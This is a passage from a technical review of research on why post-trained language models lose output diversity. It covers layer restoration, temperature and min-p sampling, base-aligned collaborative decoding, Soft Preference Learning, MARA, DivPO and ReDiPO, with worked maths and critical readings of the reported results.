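Another way to find out where the variety was lost is to undo post-training in one part of the model at a time. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Post-training changes the weights but not the architecture, so a layer from the base model fits into the same position in the aligned one. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) introduces a version of this approach called Selective Layer Restoration. It returns one unbroken run of layers to its pretrained weights and keeps the post-trained weights everywhere else, with no further training.

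The difficulty is choosing the run, since testing every option on stories or poems would be slow and subjective. They used a much simpler task, with prompts such as a request for a random integer from 0 to 5 and nothing else. The valid answers are known and each is a single token, so two numbers can be read directly from the model's probabilities:

- Validity is the total probability of the valid answers.
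- Diversity is the entropy of the probabilities among the valid answers, −Σ p·log p. It is zero if the model always gives the same valid answer, and highest if all of them are equally likely.

For each model, they tried every run of layers and chose the one that gave the highest entropy among those that kept at least 90% of the aligned model's validity. The search took an hour or less on one GPU. The chosen run was six layers in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, eleven in Gemma 2 9B and sixteen in Qwen 2.5 7B.

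The restored models then answered each of 40 questions 128 times. Every question had many correct answers. Precision is the share of answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of all known correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Model | Entropy, aligned | Entropy, restored | Coverage, aligned | Coverage, restored | Precision, aligned | Precision, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
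| Llama | 1.44 | 2.32 | 20% | 46% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma | 0.77 | 1.83 | 10% | 31% | 99.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen | 0.66 | 1.58 | 9% | 23% | 99.9% | 97.8% |

With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.44 corresponds to choosing evenly among about four answers, and 2.32 to choosing evenly among about ten. That is a large gain for a loss of roughly two points of precision. Diversity improved less in creative writing. For Llama's poems, it rose from 14.4% to 24.0%, while a judge's score for their quality fell from 79.0 to 75.4.

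The position of the layers mattered. When Zhang, Wang and Soh restored the first six layers of Llama instead, coverage stayed at 20%. With the last six, it reached only 27%, and precision fell to 90%. Gemma showed the same pattern. The Qwen comparison is harder to trust. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, and the chosen layers already extend to the last one, so the control that restored the final sixteen should have produced the same model. The paper reports 70% precision for the control and 98% for the chosen layers, so one of the two must be misdescribed. Qwen's diversity scores for poems and stories are also identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

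The paper also reports much better results on maths problems, but the test favours the method because it used only problems that the aligned model had got wrong when it took the most likely token at every step. Almost any altered model would do better on problems selected for the original's failures. Averaging the base and aligned weights raised Llama's success rate per attempt from 4.5% to 13.6%, compared with 15.4% for the restored model.

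Layer restoration shows that the damage is not spread evenly across the model. In Llama, restoring the six middle layers more than doubled the number of correct answers the model could produce, even though the other 26 of its 32 layers kept their post-trained weights. This isn't direct evidence that the aligned weights still contain the lost variety, because the restored layers come from the base model. The tables also don't include the base model's own coverage, so the fraction of the original variety that returned is unknown.

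The combination with Verbalized Sampling is more informative. The researchers asked for four answers with probabilities in each of 32 requests, so the total was again 128 answers per question. These are the coverage figures:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Diversity prompt | Restored layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 20% | 37% | 46% | 64% |
| Gemma | 10% | 19% | 31% | 36% |
| Qwen | 9% | 25% | 23% | 32% |

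The prompt alone used no base weights and still roughly doubled or tripled coverage, so the aligned models already had at least that much variety but seldom expressed it. Restoring layers increased coverage further, especially in Llama, where the combined gain was nearly the sum of the separate gains. This makes sense if the prompt mainly stops a model from repeating itself within a list, while restoration changes which answers are likely. Using both noticeably lowered Llama's precision, to 92.4%.

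Layer restoration comes closer to a repair than any prompt does because it changes the model's default behaviour. Layers chosen using random digits and letters also worked for poems and factual questions. The method needs the base model only once, and the new model runs as fast as the old one. But the tests covered writing, questions and maths, not refusals, which post-training also put into those layers. All three models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

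### Why a higher temperature helps so little

Most people who want more varied output raise the sampling temperature, T, which changes each token's probability p to p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In theory, this could exactly reverse the narrowing caused by typicality bias. If the bias raised the base model's probabilities to the power γ, setting T = γ would restore them. In the earlier example with γ = 4, this would turn joke probabilities of 87%, 11% and 2% back into the original 50%, 30% and 20%.

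That calculation treats each joke as a single choice, but the temperature applies to every token, and at every step a huge number of tokens in the vocabulary would make no sense. Suppose at some point in a sentence one token has a probability of 95.4%, nine good alternatives have 0.5% each, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.1%.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite token | 95.4% | 57% |
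| Nine good alternatives, in total | 4.5% | 16% |
| Nonsensical tokens, in total | 0.1% | 27% |

The good alternatives have gained probability, but the nonsensical tokens have gained far more in total because there are so many of them. At that rate, the model would write twenty tokens without a nonsensical one in only about two of every thousand attempts.

The usual solution is to exclude the least likely tokens. Min-p sampling, for example, drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With that fraction set to one tenth, it would remove all the nonsense in this example, but also all nine good alternatives.

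Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and traced the problem to two faults in the probabilities themselves. The fault in the example is what they call poor shape calibration, where a few valid tokens get too much probability and a long tail sits behind them. The other is poor order calibration, where valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking, so no cutoff can separate them.

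They also prove that the shape problem gets worse with length. They define diversity as exp(H)/|V|, where H is the entropy over valid answers and |V| is the number of valid answers, so it equals 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. If probabilities fall geometrically with rank and m steps have more than one valid token, diversity can be at most about (1/2)^m as the required validity approaches 100%, even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. With ten such steps, that is about 0.1%. Real distributions are only roughly geometric, so the exponential decline matters more than the exact limit.

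Their experiments give some of the best evidence that the variety is still in the weights. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for a random US state and, whenever n tokens were valid at a step, kept only the n top-ranked tokens. Over a range of temperatures, this rule could reach perfect validity and perfect diversity. The aligned model therefore ranked every state above everything that wasn't a state, and ordinary sampling failed only because it had no information about where to cut off the ranking.

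For open-ended text, which was harder, Banayeeanzade and colleagues judged a token valid if the model could continue from it to an acceptable answer. When they restricted only the first two tokens of each answer to valid ones, average diversity was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter and 0.25 with no filter. Scores varied a lot between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The valid options were in the model's distribution, but finding them meant completing a text from each candidate token and having a judge assess it, which is far too much work for everyday use.

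In the layer restoration study, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 with min-p filtering increased Llama's coverage from 20% to 33% with almost no loss of precision. But the answers were only a few tokens long, which left few steps at which sampling could go wrong, and restoring layers at the original temperature still did better. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much of the distribution's shape comes from pretraining and how much from each later stage, so RLHF is not necessarily the cause.

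### Decoding with the base model alongside

If the aligned model can't direct a user to good alternatives, the base model might help supply them. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) switches between the two models within a single answer. In the best version of the method, the aligned model handles punctuation and formatting. For other words, the base model writes the next one if the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. Otherwise the aligned model writes it. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text, which increases variety.

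Collaboration is meant to combine the base model's diversity with the aligned model's quality. In a preliminary test with Llama 3 8B, the base model gave an average of 8.1 answers with different meanings out of ten, and the aligned model gave 2.6, but a reward model scored their quality at 1.3 and 7.6 respectively. To compare methods, Wang and colleagues varied each one's settings and measured how much of the space between high diversity and high quality it covered. Collaboration scored 0.40, against 0.26 for the strongest alternative and 0.19 for the aligned model with its temperature varied. Four annotators preferred collaboration to the aligned model for diversity on 79% of prompts in one dataset and 64% in another, and rated its quality higher on both.

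The rule for switching matters fairly little. On one benchmark, random switching scored 0.45 for coverage and the best rule scored 0.47, although the gap was wider (0.41 against 0.45) for diversity of meaning alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from involving the base model. When Wang and colleagues paired two aligned models instead, the score was 0.01. That score exaggerates the failure, because the measure rewards a wide range of settings and two similar models offer hardly any range. The result still makes it unlikely that just any second model would work.

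A workaround like this requires both models in memory, and the best rule uses predictions from both, which should roughly double the computation per token. A developer could accept the extra computation and memory use for a creative writing mode, but outsiders can use the method only with open models. The base model also never learned to refuse anything, and it contributes most at the start of an answer, where refusals usually begin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity could amplify harmful output, and recommend running the method with ordinary content filters.

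### Present for some tasks, partly lost for others

The case that the lost variety is still in the weights but seldom expressed is strong for short factual answers. As expected, the experiment with US states showed that post-training had not made the model forget Wyoming. The evidence is weaker for poems, because the Tulu experiment measured how varied they were, not whether they were the kinds of poem the base model would write.

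The evidence for real loss comes mainly from Olmo 3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of questions. After post-training, that share fell to just over 19% for the final Think and Instruct models. On geometry problems, it rose from 50% to 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether a missing answer is gone or just rare, but a user who stops after 16 won't see it in either case.

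The Instruct line's second round of supervised training offers some evidence, because it started from a model whose diversity had already collapsed. According to task-by-task figures from Karouzos and colleagues, that training closed 89% of the gap to the base model's diversity on TruthfulQA, but only 13% on PRISM, 12% on stories and 1% on one set of programming problems. Diversity fell further on two other tasks. Some of the regained variety may have come from the new examples rather than the base model. The results still vary too much between tasks to support a single conclusion. Little variety returned in stories or in PRISM's questions, on which reasonable people disagree, and users have good reason to want it in both.

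The gain didn't last on TruthfulQA either. DPO cut the diversity score from 0.327 to 0.158, less than half of the base model's 0.353. Broader examples in the supervised stage are of limited use if later preference training removes the variety.

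## Soft Preference Learning: changing the penalty in the RLHF objective

If preference training removes the variety that better examples restored, an obvious next step is to change the preference training itself. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes a small change to the objective, called Soft Preference Learning. It splits the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights, so a developer can encourage more varied answers without also keeping the model closer to its base model.

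### How a modest majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A and the rest prefer answer B. A reward model that fits these ratings perfectly sets exp(r(A))/exp(r(B)) equal to p/(1 − p), the odds among the raters. The exact solution of the RLHF objective then raises those odds to the power 1/β:

π(A)/π(B) = (π_base(A)/π_base(B)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

This is the two-outcome proposition of Slocum and colleagues, written as a ratio. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer A, the base model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one. The optimal model under either RLHF or DPO then gives A 99.9999% of the time.

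The arithmetic is the same whether the raters hold different political views or don't much care which of two synonyms a sentence uses. Slocum and colleagues also imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. At β = 0.1, the optimal model would use the more popular technique about 98% of the time, so it would almost always fail if only the other technique works.

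Developers sometimes want near-certainty, though. If 80% of raters spot an error and 20% miss it, the model should always side with the 80%. Slocum and colleagues accept this. In one of their datasets, raters disagree 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably noise, in which case amplifying the majority works like a vote. The objective treats noise and real differences of opinion the same way.

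The paper attributes the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which is slightly odd, since without the penalty the model would give A every time. Diversity falls because the penalty is too weak for the size of the reward gap.

### Splitting the penalty

The KL divergence is a difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = H(π, π_base) − H(π).

The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π·log π, is high when many answers are likely. The cross-entropy, H(π, π_base) = −Σ π·log π_base, is high when the model gives answers that the base model finds improbable. Ordinary RLHF rewards entropy and penalises cross-entropy with the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, τ (α in the original paper), and maximises

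E[r(x,y)] + τ · H(π) − β · H(π, π_base).

Written as a single average over the model's answers, this is E[r + β·log π_base − τ·log π]. If we define

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x)^(β/τ) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x),

the objective equals τ·log Z(x) − τ·KL(π ‖ π*), so π* is the new optimum, by the same argument as for ordinary RLHF. Setting τ = β gives back ordinary RLHF. With a larger τ, the optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power β/τ and rescaled, which amounts to a temperature of τ/β applied to whole answers.

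In the 80/20 example, with β fixed at 0.1, the new weight has this effect:

| τ | τ/β | Probability of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 94% |
| 1 | 10 | 80% |

At τ = 1, the model's answers match the raters' preferences, apart from a weak pull towards whatever the base model favours. Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation, but found the method worked best at lower values of τ. Their sample stories use τ/β = 2, and their maths results use 1.1 and 1.2, where the formula still predicts that the model will almost always give the majority's answer when raters split 80/20.

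Raising β in ordinary DPO to 0.2 would also bring the majority answer down to 99.9%, because the effect of the raters' odds depends only on the weight that divides the reward. Unlike raising β, the split also lowers the exponent on the base model from 1 to 0.5. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all their runs and did not compare the split with ordinary DPO at a larger β, so it is hard to tell how much the split itself contributes. Other evidence suggests that simply raising β may not solve the problem. It lowered diversity in the summarisation experiments of Kirk and colleagues. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for maths, a larger KL weight delayed collapse but left accuracy well below that of the paper's own method, which varies the prompts during training.

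In practice no reinforcement learning is necessary. The same substitution that produces DPO gives a loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

loss = −log σ( τ · log(π(A|x)/π(B|x)) − β · log(π_base(A|x)/π_base(B|x)) ).

### What the split could do about typicality bias

The extra weight offers a way to counter the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues measured. Neither group makes the following calculation, but it needs only their two formulas. If the reward is r_true + a·log π_base, the optimum under Soft Preference Learning becomes

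π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^((β + a)/τ) · exp(r_true(x,y)/τ).

Setting τ = β + a returns the exponent on the base model to 1, so equally good answers regain their original proportions. In the earlier example with three jokes, the bias a was three times β. If β is 0.1 and a is 0.3, setting τ to 0.4 restores the base model's 50%, 30% and 20% exactly.

The drawback is that the model favors quality less strongly. An answer whose true quality is 0.2 higher had its odds multiplied by 7.4 when τ was 0.1, but at τ = 0.4 the factor is only about 1.6. Strengthening the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF to β = 0.4 would weaken the preference for quality just as much, but would do less than the split penalty to reduce the bias toward typical answers. It would still leave an exponent of 1.75, so the most typical joke would keep a 62% share.

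However, a developer would have to know *a* to choose τ, and the effect of *a* depends on the length of the answer because Zhang and colleagues estimated it per token. With their estimate of 0.57 and β = 0.1, the right τ would be about 0.129 for a 20-token joke and 0.103 for a 200-token story, so no single value suits both. The correction also doesn't restore variety that a model lost during supervised fine-tuning.

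### More varied answers, and fewer correct first attempts

For their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chat responses. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts and compared Soft Preference Learning, at values of τ/β from 1 to 11, with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures. Some of the DPO runs also used filters such as min-p. Pairing three measures of quality with three of diversity gave nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning achieved a better trade-off than plain temperature scaling in all nine, and in six it also beat DPO with every filter. Most of the measures came from a language model judge or a trained reward model, and there was no human evaluation.

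In the paper's sample stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied, but one story broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning at τ/β = 2 varied the names and relatives in readable prose, though one story introduced someone called Brenden without explaining who he was.

One advantage of flattening the probabilities of whole answers is that the answers keep their ranking. Suppose a model starts 70% of its answers with "the" and finishes them in one of two equally likely ways, and starts the other 30% with "a" and always finishes them the same way.

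| Answer | Original | Temperature 2 on each token | Temperature 2 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The", first ending | 35% | 30% | 34% |
| "The", second ending | 35% | 30% | 34% |
| "A", only ending | 30% | 40% | 32% |

Token-level temperature makes the least likely answer the most likely one because it adjusts the first word without regard to what follows. Flattening the distribution over whole answers preserves their order of likelihood, but it can still produce gibberish because nonsensical answers far outnumber good ones and flattening also raises their total probability. Soft Preference Learning probably stays coherent because its loss compares only pairs of readable responses, so training doesn't directly make nonsense more likely.

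For the maths experiments, the team took a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model and trained it further on UltraFeedback, a broad preference dataset. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K (school maths) and 200 from the harder MATH, and counted a problem as solved if any of its solutions was right.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft, τ/β = 1.1 | Soft, τ/β = 1.2 |
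|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

Variety helps with hard problems because slightly raising a tiny success rate can greatly raise the chance of solving the problem over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts is 12%, and at 0.5% it is 47%. DPO also wasted attempts, since 30% to 40% of its 128 solutions repeated earlier ones.

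The best τ/β setting differed between the two datasets, and the higher one did worse than ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. Soft Preference Learning's advantage over temperature scaling also depended on the sampler. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p filtering to every method, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems. Soft Preference Learning also lowers accuracy for users who make only one attempt. On easy GSM8K problems, it fell from 34.2% with DPO to 24.3% at τ/β = 1.1.

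To measure the range of viewpoints, the team generated 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test and had GPT-4o mini rate each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For the median statement, ratings were about as spread out with Soft Preference Learning at τ/β = 2 as with DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and more spread out than with ordinary DPO. Some of the spread at high temperature comes from text that barely makes sense. Soft Preference Learning stayed readable, but one of its published responses cites in support a Frantz Fanon quotation that looks invented. The test also doesn't specify how common each view should be, so the claim of proportional representation remains untested.

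On multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO made the model's calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning, while Soft Preference Learning with higher values of τ/β made it better, with similar accuracy. Slocum and colleagues report no comparison with temperature scaling for these questions, where it matters most because each answer is a single letter. A temperature on the whole answer is therefore the same as a temperature on one token, so in theory ordinary DPO at a temperature of τ/β would be just as well calibrated without retraining.

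Soft Preference Learning comes close to a repair by the five checks. It changes the model's default behaviour, and a model trained on general preferences also became more varied on maths problems. It needs the base model only during training, and generating answers takes no extra computation. But a developer has to retrain the model to change the level of variety, whereas a user can change the temperature with every request. The method also loses accuracy on single attempts. None of the experiments tested refusals or models larger than 7 billion parameters.

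### Is KL-regularized reinforcement learning designed to collapse?

A new weight may seem too small a change if the whole approach is at fault. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model can lose its diversity by solving the training problem correctly. Their central result is the exact solution written for two answers:

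log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_base(A)/π_base(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

If two answers are equally likely under the base model, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10^43 times as likely as the other. If their rewards are equal, the original ratio between their probabilities stays the same whatever β is. Equal rewards are common in maths training, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1, so an unusual correct method never becomes more likely relative to the usual one.

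"Collapse" is a loose term for the equal-reward case. GX-Chen and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have a high probability, but a base model that uses one correct method nine times out of ten falls short of that before any reinforcement learning. At the optimum, training leaves this imbalance unchanged.

Actual training can make it much worse. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The theorem doesn't predict this, because the optimum would keep the starting proportions. With such a weak penalty, a mixture and a single answer score almost the same under the objective, so chance early in training may decide the outcome.

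Their proposed change, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards of good answers. In each batch it takes all answers above a quality threshold and picks the one that the base model finds most likely, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_base(z) − log π_base(y)).

The bonus exactly offsets the base model's preference, so the new optimum gives all good answers the same probability. With β = 0.1, a correct answer that is nine times rarer than z gets a bonus of 0.22. With the bonus, many runs on the task with 1 and 2 produced both numbers about equally often.

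Results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on real user prompts and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. Adding MARA to the training algorithm raised this score from 1.28 to 1.45. It also raised the average number of functionally distinct answers from 3.88 to 4.14, a difference about as large as the standard errors. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.192 to 0.186, compared with 0.220 before training. A version that swapped the two models in the KL divergence (forward KL) did better, with 4.62 distinct answers and a diversity of 0.193.

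Other researchers blame the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the usual, "mode-seeking" direction, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a flexible enough model can match a varied target in either direction, and that a forward penalty can itself produce a narrow target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the latter point. The forward penalty is gentler than the usual one, but it doesn't prevent collapse. If the base model uses the best-rewarded strategy half the time, a model trained with a forward penalty is guaranteed to use it at least 95% of the time once the reward gap reaches ten times β. With the usual penalty and two strategies, a gap of three times β is enough.

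The theorem is a stronger objection to the usual settings than to RLHF itself. In its ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the claim to "common settings", such as weak penalties and equal rewards for correct answers. Those settings include much of RLHF. If raters split 80/20 between two answers, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice almost every time. The optimum never rules out any answer completely, but it can leave one with a chance of one in a million. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore goes too far when it presents the lack of zero probabilities as proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse.

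Reward gaps still have an exponential effect in Soft Preference Learning, with τ in place of β. But both it and MARA keep the reward and a link to the base model, and the optimum of each can spread probability over many good answers. Preference training can therefore aim for variety if developers choose a target that includes it and accept some loss elsewhere.

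## DivPO and ReDiPO: choosing preference pairs that favour uncommon good answers

Soft Preference Learning changes the training objective, but a developer can also keep the ordinary DPO loss and change the pairs of answers the model learns from. If the preferred answer in each pair tends to be the more unusual one, the model should learn to vary its answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, DivPO. ReDiPO followed in May 2026 with a different rule for choosing the pairs.

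### How DivPO chooses a pair

DivPO starts from an aligned model, which writes a pool of answers to each prompt. A reward model scores the answers, and DivPO marks off a band at each end of the range of scores, each covering a fraction ρ of that range. The preferred answer is the rarest one in the top band, and the rejected answer is the most common one in the bottom band.

The simplest measure of rarity is −log π(y|x), which is high for answers the model is unlikely to give. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried counting how often an answer's words appeared in the pool, and asking a language model to pick the most and least unusual answers.

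Suppose the prompt asks for a job for the main character of a short story, and the pool contains six answers:

| Answer | Reward | Chance that the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Detective | 9.0 | 40% |
| Private investigator | 8.6 | 20% |
| Bell-founder | 8.0 | 1% |
| Lighthouse keeper | 6.4 | 5% |
| Someone with a job | 3.6 | 10% |
| Blue | 3.0 | 0.1% |

The rewards span 6 points, so with ρ = 0.2 each band is 1.2 points wide. The top band contains the first three answers and the bottom band the last two. Ordinary DPO usually pairs the best answer with the worst, here "detective" with "blue". The model already produces "detective" 40% of the time and almost never produces "blue", so training on this pair does nothing to increase variety. DivPO pairs "bell-founder" with "someone with a job", which makes a good but rare answer more likely and a bad but fairly common one less likely.

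With ρ = 0, DivPO picks the same pair as DPO. With ρ = 0.5, the bands meet in the middle and every answer is eligible. With ρ = 0.2, the most overused good answer, "detective", can lose probability only indirectly, because its reward keeps it in the top band and it can never be the rejected answer.

### What DivPO gained

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on three tasks. The first was to invent a person, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. The original model named more than 10% of these people Astrid. The team generated 10,000 people with each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of outputs in the correct format.

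| Model | Unique attributes, average | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In the online versions, the model generates new pools as it trains, so DivPO measures rarity against the model's current outputs. The reported 45.6% gain is the percentage-point difference between the two online rows. In relative terms, the online DivPO model was more than six times as diverse as the online DPO model. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, gave the two models similar scores.

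The task was unusually favourable, though. Training and testing used the same single prompt, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on other requests. Every person in the correct format also earned the same reward, so Lanchantin and colleagues drew both the preferred and the rejected answer from all the valid ones. A valid but common answer such as Astrid could therefore be the rejected one, which rarely happens under the general recipe.

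The second task was to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ = 0.3, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more unique words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. The 74.6% figure covers only the five-word lists, though the paper calls it an increase in story diversity. When the original Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from each list, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more unique words than those from DPO's and 6% more than those from Llama's own.

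For the third task, the team trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Unique words in 32 answers | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 1,393 | 23.6% |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.3% |

At ρ = 0.4, DivPO produced 46% more unique words than DPO and won slightly more often. That is a good result for a method that changes only which pairs go into training, but DivPO still produced just 4% more unique words than Llama did before the training. On general requests, DivPO mostly prevented a further loss of diversity and recovered little of what earlier post-training had removed.

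### Varied or just a different length?

A longer answer tends to contain more unique words, so counting them favours longer answers. At ρ = 0.5, the DivPO model's answers were twice as long as the DPO model's, which probably explains much of the increase to 1,910. Other measures favour shorter answers. For example, the share of words that are unique falls as a text gets longer, because words such as "the" recur.

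The same problem affects the choice of training pairs. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens with an average −log probability of 2, and another has 100 tokens with an average of 1. The longer answer is rarer by the total (100 versus 40), but the shorter one is rarer by the average. A rule that seems to select unusual answers may therefore be selecting short or long ones.

In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) had models write five-sentence stories that included three given words, then applied DivPO's selection rule with entropy as the measure of diversity. The preferred stories were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write less without becoming more inventive.

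Their alternative, Diverse-NS, controls for length. The model first writes a story as usual, then redrafts it under instructions that discourage repetition. The redraft becomes the preferred answer only if it has higher entropy and reward than the first draft, its reward is at least the median for first drafts, and the two differ in length by no more than five words. The stories in the final 3,000 pairs differed in length by an average of 1.35 words.

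To evaluate the trained models, Deshpande and colleagues compared the diversity of each story with that of earlier stories of the same length. On most of these adjusted measures, Diverse-NS beat DivPO for Olmo 2 7B. It also helped on Lanchantin's persona task, which neither model had trained on:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unique names | Unique cities | Unique occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65% | 33% | 41% |
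| DivPO | 61% | 31% | 39% |
| Diverse-NS | 69% | 42% | 49% |

Each figure comes from only 100 outputs, so differences of a few points may be chance. The effect on quality is also less clear than the paper suggests. According to the text, Diverse-NS raised the reward of Llama's stories above the original level, but the table shows a drop from 0.145 to 0.141, while DivPO's score rose to 0.150. No human readers judged the stories. The length control didn't fully work, since models trained on pairs of equal length still began to write longer stories.

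Deshpande and colleagues do not show that DivPO's original gains came from length. The word lists all had five words, and the personas were short and followed a fixed format. Length is a more plausible factor in the general chat results, where DivPO's answers at ρ = 0.4 were 12% longer than DPO's. That could account for part of the 46% gain in unique words, but probably not most of it.

### ReDiPO: comparing answers of similar quality

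DivPO can promote a rare answer only if the aligned model writes it at least once in the pool. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore added answers from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, builds its training pairs in five steps:

1. The aligned model and its base model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The aligned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep their content.
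3. A safety classifier removes harmful answers, and a reward filter removes those that score below 85% of the average for the aligned model's own answers.
4. Each remaining answer y receives a diversity score D(y) = 1 − max sim(y, y′), where sim is similarity in meaning and the maximum is over all the other answers y′. An answer with a near-duplicate in the pool scores close to zero.
5. The method pairs answers whose rewards differ by no more than a set amount, prefers the one with the higher diversity score, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps in diversity.

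The aligned model then trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

In the example with six jobs, the reward filter would remove "someone with a job" and "blue". With a tolerance of one point, "bell-founder" could be paired with "detective" or "private investigator", and would be the preferred answer in either pair. The two detectives are each other's nearest neighbours, so they have the same diversity score and the model would learn nothing from a pair of them. Unlike DivPO at ρ = 0.2, ReDiPO trains directly against "detective", the answer the model overuses. ReDiPO also requires at least ten answers per prompt, which this example leaves out.

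Samuel and colleagues used about 5,500 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions. They tested the results on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that each have many possible answers. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a trained classifier groups answers that are functionally the same. The score is the average number of groups per prompt, so 10 means every answer was different.

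| Model | Base | Aligned | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO increased the number of distinct answers by 134%, 33% and 44% compared with the aligned models, while DivPO's changes of 0%, −6% and −4% were all within the margin of error. ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. That gap may overstate the base model's advantage, because the count of distinct answers also includes bad ones.

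The published samples show a partial gain in variety. Asked to name a combat sport, the aligned Llama model said boxing eight times out of ten. After ReDiPO it said boxing four times and also named wrestling, judo, karate and Brazilian jiu-jitsu. For a prompt about underground monsters, ReDiPO's Qwen model produced ten different creatures, but seven of their names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", as the aligned model's names often did. None of the base model's names contained either word.

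The models mostly kept their ability to follow instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit constraints such as a minimum length, accuracy went from 81.7% to 81.2% for Qwen and from 82.3% to 84.3% for OLMo. Llama's fell from 74.3% to 68.4%, a possible side effect that the paper's summary of its results omits. Scores for general chat quality changed little. The largest drop was Qwen's, from 7.45 to 7.04 out of 10.

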